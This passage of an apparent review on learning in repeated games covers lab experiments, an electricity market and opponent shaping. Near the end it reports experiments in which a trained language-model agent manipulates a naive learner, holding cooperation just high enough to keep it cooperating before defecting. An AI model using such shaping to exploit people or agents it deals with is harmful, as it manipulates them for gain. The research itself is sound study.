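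It is less clear why McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's agents cooperate at all, because equal learning rates lead to defection in Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulation. Chance differences in which partners agents meet could have the same effect as noise, but cooperation also emerged in McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's calculations for an infinitely large population, where those differences average out.

Several other differences could matter. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin used different payoffs and much smaller steps, and in most of their work the starting probabilities were concentrated near 0 and 1, which puts more agents close to tit-for-tat. The two models also handle the limits on p and q differently. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents average the effects of all their partners before they move, so a majority of defectors can cancel the influence of a few reciprocal partners. In the other model, an agent adjusts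 after each encounter. If its forgiveness is already zero, a defector cannot lower it further, but a reciprocal partner can still raise it slightly, at least until the agent meets another defector. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences, so the results do not establish that a population with equal learning rates needs noise to cooperate.

Random encounters help in some games but not others. In a version of the dilemma where taking turns at cooperating yields more than constant mutual cooperation, fixed pairs mostly defected, while large populations with random encounters learned to alternate. In the battle of the sexes, two agents prefer different activities but would rather be together than apart. Fixed pairs soon agreed on whose preference to follow, but agents with constantly changing partners had trouble coordinating. Neither arrangement efficiently reached the best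 outcome in dilemmas where a cooperator and a defector together receive less than two defectors.

### Beyond reactive strategies

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents can choose any point in the square, which avoids a common source of bias, restricting agents to a few strategies. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) shows that a model with only always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat overestimates cooperation among imitators, compared with one that includes every deterministic strategy based on the partner's last move. The full square still leaves out strategies that depend on an agent's own last move.

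Such strategies could not exploit generous tit-for-tat. Glynatsi and colleagues proved that if one player reacts only to the other's last n moves, the other can do no better than follow a fixed rule based on its own last n moves. Against a reactive strategy with n = 1, remembering more than one round therefore brings no extra payoff. They also found a counterpart of generous tit-for-tat for agents that count their partner's defections over the last n rounds. Full cooperation remains an equilibrium for these agents if each defection lowers the chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb). These results concern equilibria, and learners with more options might still adapt differently.

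One alternative is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both players made the same choice and defects after they made different ones. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and found that memory-one strategies generally produced more cooperation than reactive ones. When payoffs only weakly influenced which strategies spread, variants of win-stay, lose-shift were the most favoured strategies for c/b up to about 0.45, while among reactive strategies, generous ones were the most favoured only up to about 0.25.

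Individual learners can reach win-stay, lose-shift as well. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied pairs of reinforcement learners that estimate the long-run value of each action after every possible outcome of the last round. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable for these learners if γ, the weight they give to a reward one round later, exceeds c/(b − c). Tit-for-tat is never stable, because the partner of a tit-for-tat player would do better by always cooperating or always defecting. In simulations with b = 5 and c = 1, pairs that began by defecting learned win-stay, lose-shift. With Wolfe and Plotkin's payoffs, c/(b − c) equals 1, so no γ below 1 would make win-stay, lose-shift stable.

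The path through tit-for-tat also appears under a learning rule quite different from gradient ascent. Geng and colleagues let agents choose among 100 reactive strategies and gradually favour those with higher long-run payoffs. Starting from an even mix, the population moved to always-defect, then tit-for-tat, then generous tit-for-tat. It then kept cycling among generous tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and a strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move. Cooperation remained close to 100 per cent throughout the cycle.

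With memory-one strategies, even a population of identical agents can learn to cooperate by following its payoff gradient. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) tested 6,561 starting strategies, each shared by the whole population. At a cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) of 0.1, 28 per cent led to full cooperation and 21 per cent to full defection, while most of the others stopped elsewhere on the boundary of the strategy space. This ratio was much lower than in Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulation, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. However, the 2023 results show that equal learning rates do not always prevent cooperation.

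McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's main simulations also used memory-one strategies, so their result does not depend on restricting agents to reactive ones. Wolfe and Plotkin leave open whether unequal learning rates have the same effect in the larger space of memory-one strategies. They note that this space includes extortionate strategies, which let an agent take the larger share of any gains from cooperation and might change what happens at the crucial stage when nobody forgives.

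## How people adjust, in the laboratory and in a new market

The learners in the last section keep to the one update rule they were programmed with, but people can drop a rule, copy someone else or try to guess what the others will do next. Experimenters study this by having people play one another for money, so that players have a reason to look ahead if doing so earns them more. Evidence from outside the laboratory is rarer, but there is a public record of firms' bids over six years in a new British electricity market.

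### Eighteen drivers on two roads

*Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) tested the two-road problem in an experiment. In each of 12 sessions, 18 people, mostly law and economics students in Bonn, chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The main road took 6 + 2m units of time when m people used it, and the side road took 12 + 3s when s people used it. Each person earned 40 points minus their travel time on each trip. With 12 people on the main road and 6 on the side road, every trip takes 30 units and nobody gains by switching. The best split for the group is 11 and 7, but it raises the total only from 180 points to 181.

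The participants did not know the formulas. In half the sessions they learned only their own travel time after each round, and in the other half they learned the times on both roads.

Average use of the side road was almost exactly at equilibrium, at 5.98 people with the first kind of feedback and 6.06 with the second. But between four and five of the 18 people changed roads in an average round, and the number on the side road fluctuated until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94 in every session. By the payoff formulas, fluctuations of this size lowered each person's payoff by a little under one point per round. If all 18 had taken whichever road was faster in the previous round, they would have averaged −14 points instead of about 9.

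Participants switched roads too rarely to be randomising as the symmetric mixed equilibrium requires. In that equilibrium, everyone independently takes the main road with probability 0.68, which would have produced 72 per cent more road changes than Selten and colleagues observed.

They also looked at how each person responded to payoffs above and below the equilibrium level of 10. About 44 per cent were direct responders, who tended to leave a road after a bad result and stay after a good one. Another 14 per cent did the opposite, and the remaining 42 per cent showed no strong tendency either way. Selten and colleagues suggest that the contrary responders expected a good result to attract other people to the same road, which would mean that these responders were forecasting how others would adjust.

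The players may also have picked up a habit that happened to earn them good payoffs. Selten and colleagues reproduced their main results with simulated players who could take the main road, take the side road, respond directly or respond contrarily. The simulated players chose each option in proportion to the total payoff it had brought them, without forecasting anything.

In every session, people who changed roads more often earned less. People who saw only their own travel time changed roads somewhat more often, probably because that was the only way to find out about the other road.

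### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

Road choice has a potential function, so myopic adjustment in small steps should settle down. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) chose games in which theory predicts cycles. Groups of eight played in three-minute periods, and each person's payoff depended on the group's average choices. Participants could choose mixtures of the three actions by clicking on a triangle, whose colours showed each mixture's current payoff. This display made it easy to respond to current payoffs but gave no help in forecasting future ones.

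All versions of the game had the same equilibrium, with 25 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 50 per cent scissors, and an average payoff of 48. In the stable version, a win raised a player's payoff by more than a loss lowered it, and best response should lead to equilibrium. In the unstable version, a loss had the larger effect, and best response should lead to a lasting cycle.

The experimenters also varied how people could adjust. In the slow condition, a person's choice moved gradually towards the point they had clicked, taking ten seconds to get from one pure action to another. In the instant condition, it jumped there. In two discrete conditions, everyone chose simultaneously in 20 rounds of nine seconds; one allowed mixtures and the other only pure actions.

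Cycles were clearest in the slow condition, where groups circled the equilibrium about eight or nine times per period, nearly always in the predicted direction. A third game reversed the order in which the actions beat one another, and groups circled the other way. This reversal would be hard to explain if people were ignoring current payoffs or already playing the equilibrium.

The theory was less accurate about the size of the cycles. In the stable game they usually became smaller from one period to the next, but they did not disappear. In the unstable game they were larger, but still smaller than exact best responses would produce, so a noisy rule such as logit fits them better. Average choices over time were fairly close to equilibrium in every condition. People in the unstable games earned between 48.8 and 50.7 on average, which is more than they would have earned in equilibrium. Players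 in Shapley's game also earn more than in equilibrium.

### A dispute about the discrete sessions

Cason and colleagues counted cycles by drawing a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and recording each time the group's average choice crossed it. Their rotation index is the number of crossings in one direction minus the number in the other, divided by the total. It is 1 or −1 if all crossings go the same way and 0 if they cancel out. They found no clear rotation in the stable game with discrete rounds.

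Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, found two errors in the counting method and recalculated the index:

| How people adjusted | Stable game | Unstable game |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly, in continuous time | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Instantly, in continuous time | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| In discrete rounds, mixtures allowed | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| In discrete rounds, single actions only | 0.13 | 0.79 |

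The two discrete results for the stable game were still not statistically different from zero. Wang and colleagues then moved the start of the line from the equilibrium towards the group's average choices. The two results rose only slightly, to 0.41 and 0.14, but became statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues concluded that cycles occur in every condition.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak in the stable game. Wang and colleagues looked for cycles by trying lines across the whole triangle, which makes a significant result by chance more likely. In the sessions that allowed only single actions, their line started at 40 per cent paper, although paper's average share was 32 per cent. Groups crossed the line 4.1 times per period in one direction and 3.3 times in the other, so any cycle was faint. Both sides agree that the unstable game has cycles even with discrete rounds.

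### Stable and unstable equilibria

In an earlier paper, *Testing the TASP* (2009), Cason, Friedman and Hopkins tested whether people stay further from an equilibrium that learning theory classes as unstable. They added a fourth action, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. Dumb pays 90 against each of the other three actions and nothing against itself. The game had a stable and an unstable version, and in equilibrium people choose Dumb half the time in both. But if people best-respond to recent play, they should gradually abandon Dumb in the unstable version and cycle among the other three actions.

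In each of 12 sessions, 12 people played against randomly chosen opponents, usually for 80 rounds. Half of the sessions paid two and a half times as much per point as the others, because higher stakes should make people respond more sharply to payoffs and so move further from an unstable equilibrium.

| Game | Dumb, low stakes | Dumb, high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 42% | 38% |
| Unstable | 37% | 26% |

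People chose Dumb least in the unstable game with high stakes. The learning theory predicts this, but equilibrium analysis does not. They still chose it about a quarter of the time, though, and its share rose over the session in all four conditions.

Individual choices also raised doubts about whether the participants learned by fictitious play. Cason and colleagues estimated a general learning model and found that people gave almost no weight to what their unchosen actions would have earned. The participants' estimated sensitivity to payoffs was also too low to produce cycles in the theoretical model. The theory correctly predicted which condition would differ from the others, but these estimates do not explain why.

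### The case for models without foresight

Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, argue that human learning can become easier to predict as the number of participants grows. They call a model "foresight-free" if it leaves out the possibility that a choice made now will change the environment or provide information useful later. They give the familiar reason that a single person has little influence in a large group, and add that people can watch how others fare, which gives them less reason to experiment.

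In an experiment by Danieli (2000), groups of four played 300 rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When each group split into two fixed pairs, people cooperated in 65 per cent of the last 50 rounds. When the four changed partners at random after every round, they cooperated in only 15 per cent. Simple learning models predict that cooperation declines over time, so they are badly wrong about the fixed pairs and much more accurate when partners change.

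Both conditions had four people in the room, and they differed in whether someone who cooperated could expect the same partner to cooperate in return. Erev and Roth treat the result as evidence about the number of agents, but they acknowledge that the pattern of interaction matters too, and that cooperation can develop even in large groups if people keep the same partner for a few rounds.

One model without foresight gives each action a score. After every round, the score moves 45 per cent of the way towards the action's latest payoff, so the last three rounds account for 83 per cent of it. Players choose actions with higher scores more often, according to a version of the logit formula. Researchers estimated the model's two parameters from people making decisions alone, then used the model to predict behaviour in ten randomly selected two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's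 loss.

The learning model predicted how a pair of people would play a game as accurately as one could by watching 16.7 other pairs play it, compared with 1.17 pairs for the equilibrium prediction.

This is an impressive result for a model with two parameters, but it comes from two-player games in which each player has a large influence on the other. The players' interests are directly opposed, so they can't gain by cooperating. Models without foresight can therefore work well in small groups too, if people have nothing to gain from building a relationship.

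### Reasoning one or two steps ahead

People can also look ahead without trying to influence anyone. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) studied a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever guesses closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins a prize. In equilibrium everyone chooses 0. *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game* (Stahl, 1996) analysed Nagel's data from versions with fractions of one half and two thirds, in which people played four rounds and learned the average after each.

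Nagel explained the guesses by how many steps of reasoning people took, an approach now called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player repeats the previous round's average, or chooses 50 in the first round. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best response to level-1 players, and so on. When the fraction is one half, the first-round guesses are 50 at level 0, 25 at level 1 and 12.5 at level 2.

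A level-1 player is a myopic agent who expects the others to repeat what they did last time. A level-2 player expects the others to adjust myopically and responds to that forecast. First-round guesses clustered around both levels. In later rounds, guesses moved towards level 2, although the clusters became harder to distinguish.

Myopic players do badly in this game because everyone moves at once and in the same direction. If the fraction is one half and all players use level 1, the average falls from 25 to 12.5 and then to 6.25, and every guess is twice the winning number. A single level-2 player would win every round. A lone driver who predicts when the whole city will switch roads has a similar advantage.

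Stahl found that people changed levels as they played. In his best model, players start with different tendencies and switch towards levels that would have done well in the previous round. This model fitted the data much better than one in which each person always uses the same level. Its players look one or two steps ahead when they guess, but they choose how far to look by checking what has worked.

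Four rounds with a single prize provide limited evidence for a general theory of reasoning. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) varied a related game and found that level-k models predicted choices well when everyone had the same information and a strong reason to match the others. The models predicted choices much less accurately when people had private information or less reason to coordinate.

### Taking turns on a road

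Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, in *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, studied road choice in groups small enough for people to influence one another. In 24 of their experiments, two people chose between a freeway and a side road in each of at least 300 rounds. If both took the freeway, each earned 0. If they split up, the one on the freeway earned 300 and the other lost 100. If both took the side road, each lost 200.

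The freeway is the better choice in every round, whatever the other person does, so the only equilibrium is for both to take it. But two people who take turns on the freeway earn an average of 100 each per round. A myopic agent would never give way, because doing so always lowers its payoff in the current round. If its partner kept alternating, it would exploit this by staying on the freeway and earning an average of 150 per round.

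In the first 50 rounds, most people earned close to 0. By the end, 17 of the 24 pairs had learned to take turns, in one example only after about 220 rounds. The instructions had helped them by saying that everyone could average 100 points with "variable, situation-dependent decisions". This hint raised the rate at which participants changed roads by 75 per cent compared with control experiments.

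Helbing and colleagues explain the delay by how long people need to stumble on the pattern. Suppose two people independently change roads with probabilities r₁ and r₂ from one round to the next. They swap roads by chance about once every

2/(r₁r₂)

rounds, which is 50 rounds if each changes a fifth of the time. In a group of four, two people must move each way at the same moment. The corresponding formula is 8/(3r⁴) when all four have the same rate r, or about 1,670 rounds. These are minimum times, since most pairs needed several chance swaps before the pattern lasted.

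Twelve experiments with groups of four confirmed that larger groups take longer to cooperate. But when two pairs who had already learned to take turns joined to form a group of four, they soon cooperated again, because the difficult part for them had been discovering the idea of taking turns.

Helbing and colleagues could not reproduce these results with the replicator equation or its relatives, because their simulated players kept choosing the freeway. They then proposed a model in which players try actions at random and learn from experience over several rounds, and it reproduced the main findings. Turn-taking is therefore strong evidence against models in which players respond only to the payoff of a single round, but it does not prove that people forecast how their partners will learn.

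The drivers in Selten and colleagues' experiment may have had no reason to try anything similar, because perfect cooperation would have earned them one extra point per round, shared among 18 people.

### Correlated choices with little information

In *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) tested how much people need to know about a game before they begin to cooperate. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' choices may depend on one another, as when drivers follow a traffic light. According to a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell, players can reach such an equilibrium without a signal like the traffic light if they switch actions in proportion to their regret, because their shared history can correlate their choices.

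In the experiment, 274 people played online in pairs that stayed together for 50 rounds. In the low-information condition, they saw only their own results and a bar for each action. For some people, the bar showed what the action had earned on average when they used it. For others, it showed what the action would have earned in the rounds when they had used their current action. In the high-information condition, people also saw their own payoff table and the other player's actions and payoffs.

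One game had three actions per player and, like Shapley's game, a cycle of best responses. Both players earn nothing in three of the nine cells. In the other six, one earns 100 and the other 200. In the only Nash equilibrium, the players randomise, land on the zero-payoff cells a third of the time and average 100 each. In the condition with little information and bars showing what each action would have earned, people landed on those cells in only 15 per cent of rounds, averaging about 127. The share was between 15 and 22 per cent in all four conditions.

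Even in the best condition, only 43 per cent of pairs had average payoffs that a correlated equilibrium could produce. That is still far more than the 11 per cent expected if average payoffs were spread evenly over all those possible in the game.

The other game was Chicken. If both players yield, each earns 500. If only one yields, that player earns 200 and the other earns 600. If neither yields, each earns 100. A myopic player whose partner is yielding will stop yielding, so myopic adjustment leads towards one of the two Nash equilibria, in which exactly one player yields.

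This happened in 85 per cent of rounds when people had little information and saw what each action would have earned. Both players yielded in 7 per cent. When people also saw the payoff table and the other player's behaviour, both yielded in 58 per cent of rounds. Friedman and colleagues found that in this condition, people were less likely to switch to an action the more it would have earned them, the opposite of what a regret rule predicts. In every other condition, in both games, people were more likely to switch to actions with higher regret.

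The comparison is imperfect because people with more information also had more time per round, and each high-information condition had only two sessions. Still, the change is large, and the people compared played the same game with the same kind of partner.

### Bidding in a new electricity market

In *Just starting out*, Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017) tested learning models on firms. National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity grid, must keep its frequency close to 50 hertz. To do this, it pays power stations to adjust their output at short notice, a service called frequency response. Stations once had to provide it at a fixed price, but from November 2005 they could name their own price each month. National Grid regularly published the bids, so firms could see what their rivals had bid.

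The researchers followed 130 generating units owned by 29 firms for six years. Demand and the set of participants were fairly stable until mid-2009, so most of the early movement in bids probably came from learning. They divide the record into three phases:

| Phase | Average price per megawatt-hour | Units changing their bid each month | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | Rose from £3.10 to £7.20 | 4 in 10 | £1 to £3 |
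| March 2007 to May 2009 | Fell to £4.80 | 3 in 10 | About £1 |
| June 2009 to October 2011 | Stayed between £4.30 and £5.10 | 3 in 10 | About £0.50 |

Bids therefore took about three and a half years, or 42 monthly rounds, to stabilise.

In the first phase, some firms experimented, some followed the leader, and others kept their bids unchanged for months. A manager at Drax, the largest seller, recalled that "to some extent it was guess work". Doraszelski and colleagues did not fit their learning models to this phase because the models do not include experimentation.

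For the second phase, they compared an equilibrium model with versions of fictitious play that differed in how quickly firms discount old bids. In the version with the fastest discounting, each firm chooses the best response to its rivals' bids from the previous month. When firms also had to learn how sensitive National Grid was to price, this version predicted the average price with an average error of £0.28. The error was £0.44 when firms gave all past months equal weight, and £0.53 for an equilibrium in which firms already knew everything relevant about demand.

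The forgetful version was still the most accurate, with an error of £0.31, even when the researchers fed its own predicted bids, rather than the real ones, into each later prediction. Versions that gave the latest month about 40 to 100 per cent of the weight fitted almost equally well. Erev and Roth's laboratory estimate of 45 per cent falls within this range.

In the third phase, the best learning models and the equilibrium model were almost equally accurate, with errors of £0.15 and £0.17. The equilibrium model's accuracy is weaker evidence for equilibrium than it seems, because Doraszelski and colleagues had to estimate the firms' costs and did so by assuming that firms made no systematic mistakes in this phase. They acknowledge that the good fit is partly a result of this assumption.

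The slow adjustment cost firms little. RWE, one of the largest, changed its bids in only 15 of the 72 months. With perfect hindsight it could have earned about £768,000, or 3 per cent, more over the six years. Most firms' bids were 15 to 20 per cent away from the most profitable ones, but profits changed so little with the bid that firms had little to gain from closer attention.

Firms also showed signs of looking ahead. In late 2007 Drax raised its bid for exactly two months, which gave its rivals a chance to follow, and lowered it again when none did. The study shows that myopic learning predicted prices better than equilibrium while the market was adjusting, but it did not compare myopic learning with a model in which firms forecast their rivals' reactions, as Drax seems to have done.

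### Conditions that favour myopic models

Keeping the same partner matters most when both can gain from cooperating. Danieli's participants cooperated four times as often with fixed partners as with changing ones. In Friedman and colleagues' three-action game, where players have little to gain by cooperating, a regret rule described people fairly well even though partners stayed the same for 50 rounds. A myopic model is therefore reasonable for strangers, changing partners and opponents with directly conflicting interests, but poor for two people who can reward each other.

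Erev and Roth report that foresight-free models work well when people find out what their other options would have earned. When people see only their own results, these models predict that a few bad outcomes will put them off a risky option for good. But people do try it again, which suggests that they value the information. The models can work less well when people know more about their partner, as in the games of Chicken, because this knowledge helps people recognise an opportunity to cooperate.

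The effect of group size is harder to judge. A larger group reduces each person's influence and makes turn-taking harder to discover, and both effects favour myopic models. But the experiments with 18 drivers and with two also differed in how much people could gain by cooperating, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to group size alone. A large group also does not make myopic models accurate if everyone adjusts at once in a predictable direction, as in the guessing game. Myopic models did better in the electricity market, where most units kept the same bid from one month to the next and each month's bids were a good guide to the next month's.

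## What a participant who looks ahead can gain

When Drax raised its bid for two months in 2007, it probably gave up some profit for a chance to change what its rivals did next. The attempt failed because none of them raised their bids in response. An agent that knows how the others adjust can work out in advance whether giving up profit now will earn it more later.

### A firm that knows how its rival adjusts

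Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and receive a price equal to 12 minus their total output. If the rival produces q, a firm's best response is to produce (12 − q)/2. In the only Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Two myopic firms that keep responding to each other's last output converge to this equilibrium.

Now suppose one firm knows that its rival always best-responds to the output it has just seen. If the firm keeps producing L, the rival settles at (12 − L)/2, which leaves a price of (12 − L)/2 and gives the firm a profit of

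L(12 − L)/2

The first firm's profit is highest at L = 6. The rival then produces 3, the price is 3, and the first firm earns 18 while the rival earns 9. Economists call the first firm a Stackelberg leader and the rival a follower.

The leader earns less at first, because the rival still produces 4 units in the first round that the leader produces 6. The price is then 2, and the leader earns 12 instead of 16. From the next round it earns 18, which puts it ahead in total from the fourth round. The leader must also keep passing up a higher immediate profit. Producing 4.5 units, the best response to a rival that produces 3, would earn it 20.25 in that round, but the rival would then expand again.

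A firm that predicts the rival's output perfectly each time and best-responds to it still ends up producing 4 units and earning a profit of 16. The extra 2 needed to reach 18 comes from influencing the rival's output.

Influencing a rival with a long memory costs the leader more profit. Suppose the rival uses fictitious play and has already seen the leader produce 4 units for ten rounds. Each new round at 6 raises the average it responds to only slightly, so the leader's profit doesn't return to 16 until the 21st round, and its total profit doesn't exceed what it would have earned by staying at 4 until the 60th. A leader that expected the market to last 40 rounds would do better to stay at 4.

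### People against five learning programs

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, put people in this position. Their market is the one above with outputs nine times as large and profits 81 times as large. In equilibrium each side produces 36 and earns 1,296 per round, while a leader produces 54 and earns 1,458.

The experiment had 681 first-time players, most of them on the internet, who also played 580 repeat games. Each game lasted 40 rounds. Players knew that their opponent was a program with a fixed algorithm, but not which one. The program used best response, fictitious play or one of three other rules. Imitate-the-best copies whichever side earned more in the last round, reinforcement learning repeats outputs that have been very profitable, and trial and error keeps moving its output in one direction as long as profit rises. The researchers added random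 noise to every program except reinforcement learning, which is already random.

They counted a player as a leader if the player produced at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds:

| Program | People's average output (internet) | Program's average output (internet) | Leaders, first game | Leaders, repeat games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52.0 | 27.8 | 19% | 32% |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 | 14% | 25% |
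| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 | 13% | 11% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 35.7 | 15% | 14% |
| Imitate-the-best | 46.4 | 48.4 | 15% | 11% |

The first-game figures are weak evidence of foresight, because people led almost as often against the imitator as against the other programs, even though leading against the imitator brings no benefit. The rise from 19 to 32 per cent against best response is stronger evidence, although people on the internet chose whether to play again and could pick the same opponent.

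First-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit against best response, trial and error, and fictitious play. They earned even less against reinforcement learning, and less than half as much against the imitator. In repeat games, people on average earned more than the equilibrium profit against best response and fictitious play. They gained this advantage almost at once against best response, but it grew slowly against fictitious play, as the example above would suggest. Fictitious play also kept more profit than any other program.

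Dürsch and colleagues also tested whether people were influencing the programs or only predicting them. They simulated a player who knew each program's next output exactly, including the noise, and best-responded to it, ignoring any effect on later rounds. Repeat players could not have known that much, yet they earned more than the simulated player against the best-response, reinforcement-learning, and trial-and-error programs. They could do so only by changing what the programs did later. They earned less than the simulated player against fictitious play, and far less against the imitator.

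One player found a more profitable strategy than steady leadership against the best-response program, repeating a cycle of roughly 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. Producing 108 units pushes the price to zero, but the player loses only 108 because each unit costs 1 to make. The program responds by producing nothing, and the player then sells 70 units without competition for a profit of 2,660. The next two rounds bring 1,890 and 1,638 as the program resumes production. Without noise, the cycle averages 1,520 per round, compared with 1,522 for the best possible four-round cycle. The player left two comments on the games, "tried to trick him" and then "tricked him".

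The highest profits were due more to luck. Nine of the ten best players faced reinforcement learning, which sometimes gets stuck at a very low output. The top player averaged a profit of 2,117 by playing roughly the best response to a program stuck near 10 units.

People were less aggressive when their pay depended on profit. With this incentive, people in a laboratory produced 42.3 units on average, compared with 48.7 on the internet, where the only reward was a place on a high-score list. When people in the same laboratory received a fixed 10 euros, they produced 47.7. Some of the high output online may therefore reflect low stakes more than careful steering. People also play differently against other people than against programs. Those facing programs produced 33 per cent more than the equilibrium output, whereas average output in a similar earlier experiment with two human players was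 9 per cent below equilibrium. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that players expect a human rival to retaliate, or think it unfair to lead, or doubt that a person is as easy to fool.

### Why the imitator escaped exploitation

Both firms sell at the same price, so whenever that price is above cost, the firm with the larger output earns more. An imitator therefore copies increases in output and ignores cuts.

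Suppose both firms in the small example produce 4 and the leader moves to 6. The leader earns 12 and the imitator 8, so the imitator also moves to 6. The price falls to zero and neither earns anything. If the leader returns to 4, the price rises to 2, but the imitator earns 12 and the leader 8, so the imitator stays at 6. Each increase puts the leader ahead for only one round, so no strategy can beat an imitator by more than a small margin.

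With this protection, the imitator was the only program that earned more than its human opponents, but both sides' profits fell over the 40 rounds. Some repeat players tried the opposite approach and started with a low output. Against the imitator, 16 per cent of them did this, compared with at most 3 per cent against any other program. In theory, this can't teach an imitator to lower its output, because the imitator earns more than a player who produces less.

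An imitator can become the leader without foresight, according to a result by Schipper that Dürsch and colleagues cite. If an imitator happens to produce 6 against a best-responding rival, the rival settles at 3. The imitator then earns 18 and the rival earns 9, so the imitator has nothing better to copy and stays at 6. The leader's advantage comes from keeping its output fixed, whether or not it does so on purpose.

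### Learning programs that anticipate an update

Foerster and colleagues brought the leader's reasoning into machine learning in 2018 with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). A LOLA learner takes the slope that a naive learner follows and adds a term for the effect that its own change will have on the other agent's next update.

In the duopoly, a naive rival with learning rate α changes its output q₂ at each step by α(12 − 2q₂ − q₁). If firm 1 produces one more unit, the rival's next output is lower by α, which raises the price by α on all of firm 1's q₁ units. A LOLA firm therefore follows the slope

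(12 − 2q₁ − q₂) + αq₁

in which the bracket is the naive slope and αq₁ is the value of influencing the rival. At the equilibrium of 4 and 4 the bracket is zero, but the second term is positive, so the firm expands. Against a naive rival, it settles at 6/(1.5 − α). If α is 0.5, the rival moves all the way to its best response in one step, and the LOLA firm produces exactly 6. If α is 0.1, it stops at 4.29 and earns 16.5, about a quarter of the gain available, because it counts only the rival's next update and ignores all the later ones.

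Two LOLA firms do worse than two naive ones in this market. With α at 0.5, each produces 4.8 and earns 11.5 instead of 16, because each tries to make the other produce less. LOLA has a better result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where an agent influences its partner by rewarding cooperation, and two LOLA learners arrive at tit-for-tat.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists three drawbacks of LOLA. It must know the other agent's learning rule, it depends on derivatives that are hard to estimate reliably, and it looks only one update ahead. Later methods avoid all three by letting an agent learn from experience how its behaviour changes an opponent over many updates. Researchers call LOLA and these later methods opponent shaping.

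### Language models that shape a naive learner

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted these later methods to language models. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from 2024, and reinforcement learning trained each copy to raise its own payoff. The naive learner saw only the rules and the last round, and updated its parameters after every 20-round game. The other copy, the shaper, also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. It updated only after every five games, so that its total payoff included the effects of its play on the naive learner's updates.

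After training, each pair played 100 games with these average payoffs per round:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a changed payoff for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

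In the prisoner's dilemma, both copies began by cooperating often. The shaper soon cooperated less, held its cooperation for a while at a level that kept the naive learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it to zero. In Chicken, the shaper stopped yielding early in training, so the naive learner's best response was to yield. When two naive learners play Chicken, one also ends up yielding and the other doesn't, but which one yields is random.

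The shapers did almost equally well against naive learners that started out cooperative, undecided or hostile. When two naive learners played each other, giving one a summary of the current game did not produce the same advantage, so the shapers' advantage did not come from better information alone.

The large losses in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies also depend on how badly the naive learner learned. It could have secured at least 1 per round in the dilemma by always defecting, and an average of zero in matching pennies by tossing a coin. It got much less, which means it had high regret. Under a rule with a regret guarantee, such losses could not have continued indefinitely. In chicken, by contrast, the naive learner is already playing its best response when it yields to an opponent that never does, as is the follower in the duopoly, so low regret gives no protection against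 an opponent that has committed itself in this way.

In the last two rows, shaping helps the other player. In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag. In the changed prisoner's dilemma, the researchers made mutual cooperation the shaper's most valuable outcome, and every pair learned to cooperate, although the naive learner still had the ordinary dilemma's payoffs. A more obvious change, rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, instead shifted the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperated and the naive learner defected.

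These experiments used one small model and games with two actions, each a single word or letter. We can't infer from them how well a larger model would shape other players or resist being shaped, or what would happen if the players could talk. How language models behave in such games without this training is a separate question.

### From extortion to cooperation

LOLA depends on assumptions about the other agent's learning rule, and the shapers above depend on a fixed division between agents that update often and agents that update rarely. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) dropped both in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In half the games an agent played another learning agent, and in the other half it played a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy was defined by five probabilities of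 cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they faced.

The agents learned to cooperate with one another under two methods. The first is a standard reinforcement learning method that treats other agents as part of the environment. The second is a new method in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and favours actions with higher predicted payoffs, much as the logit rule does.

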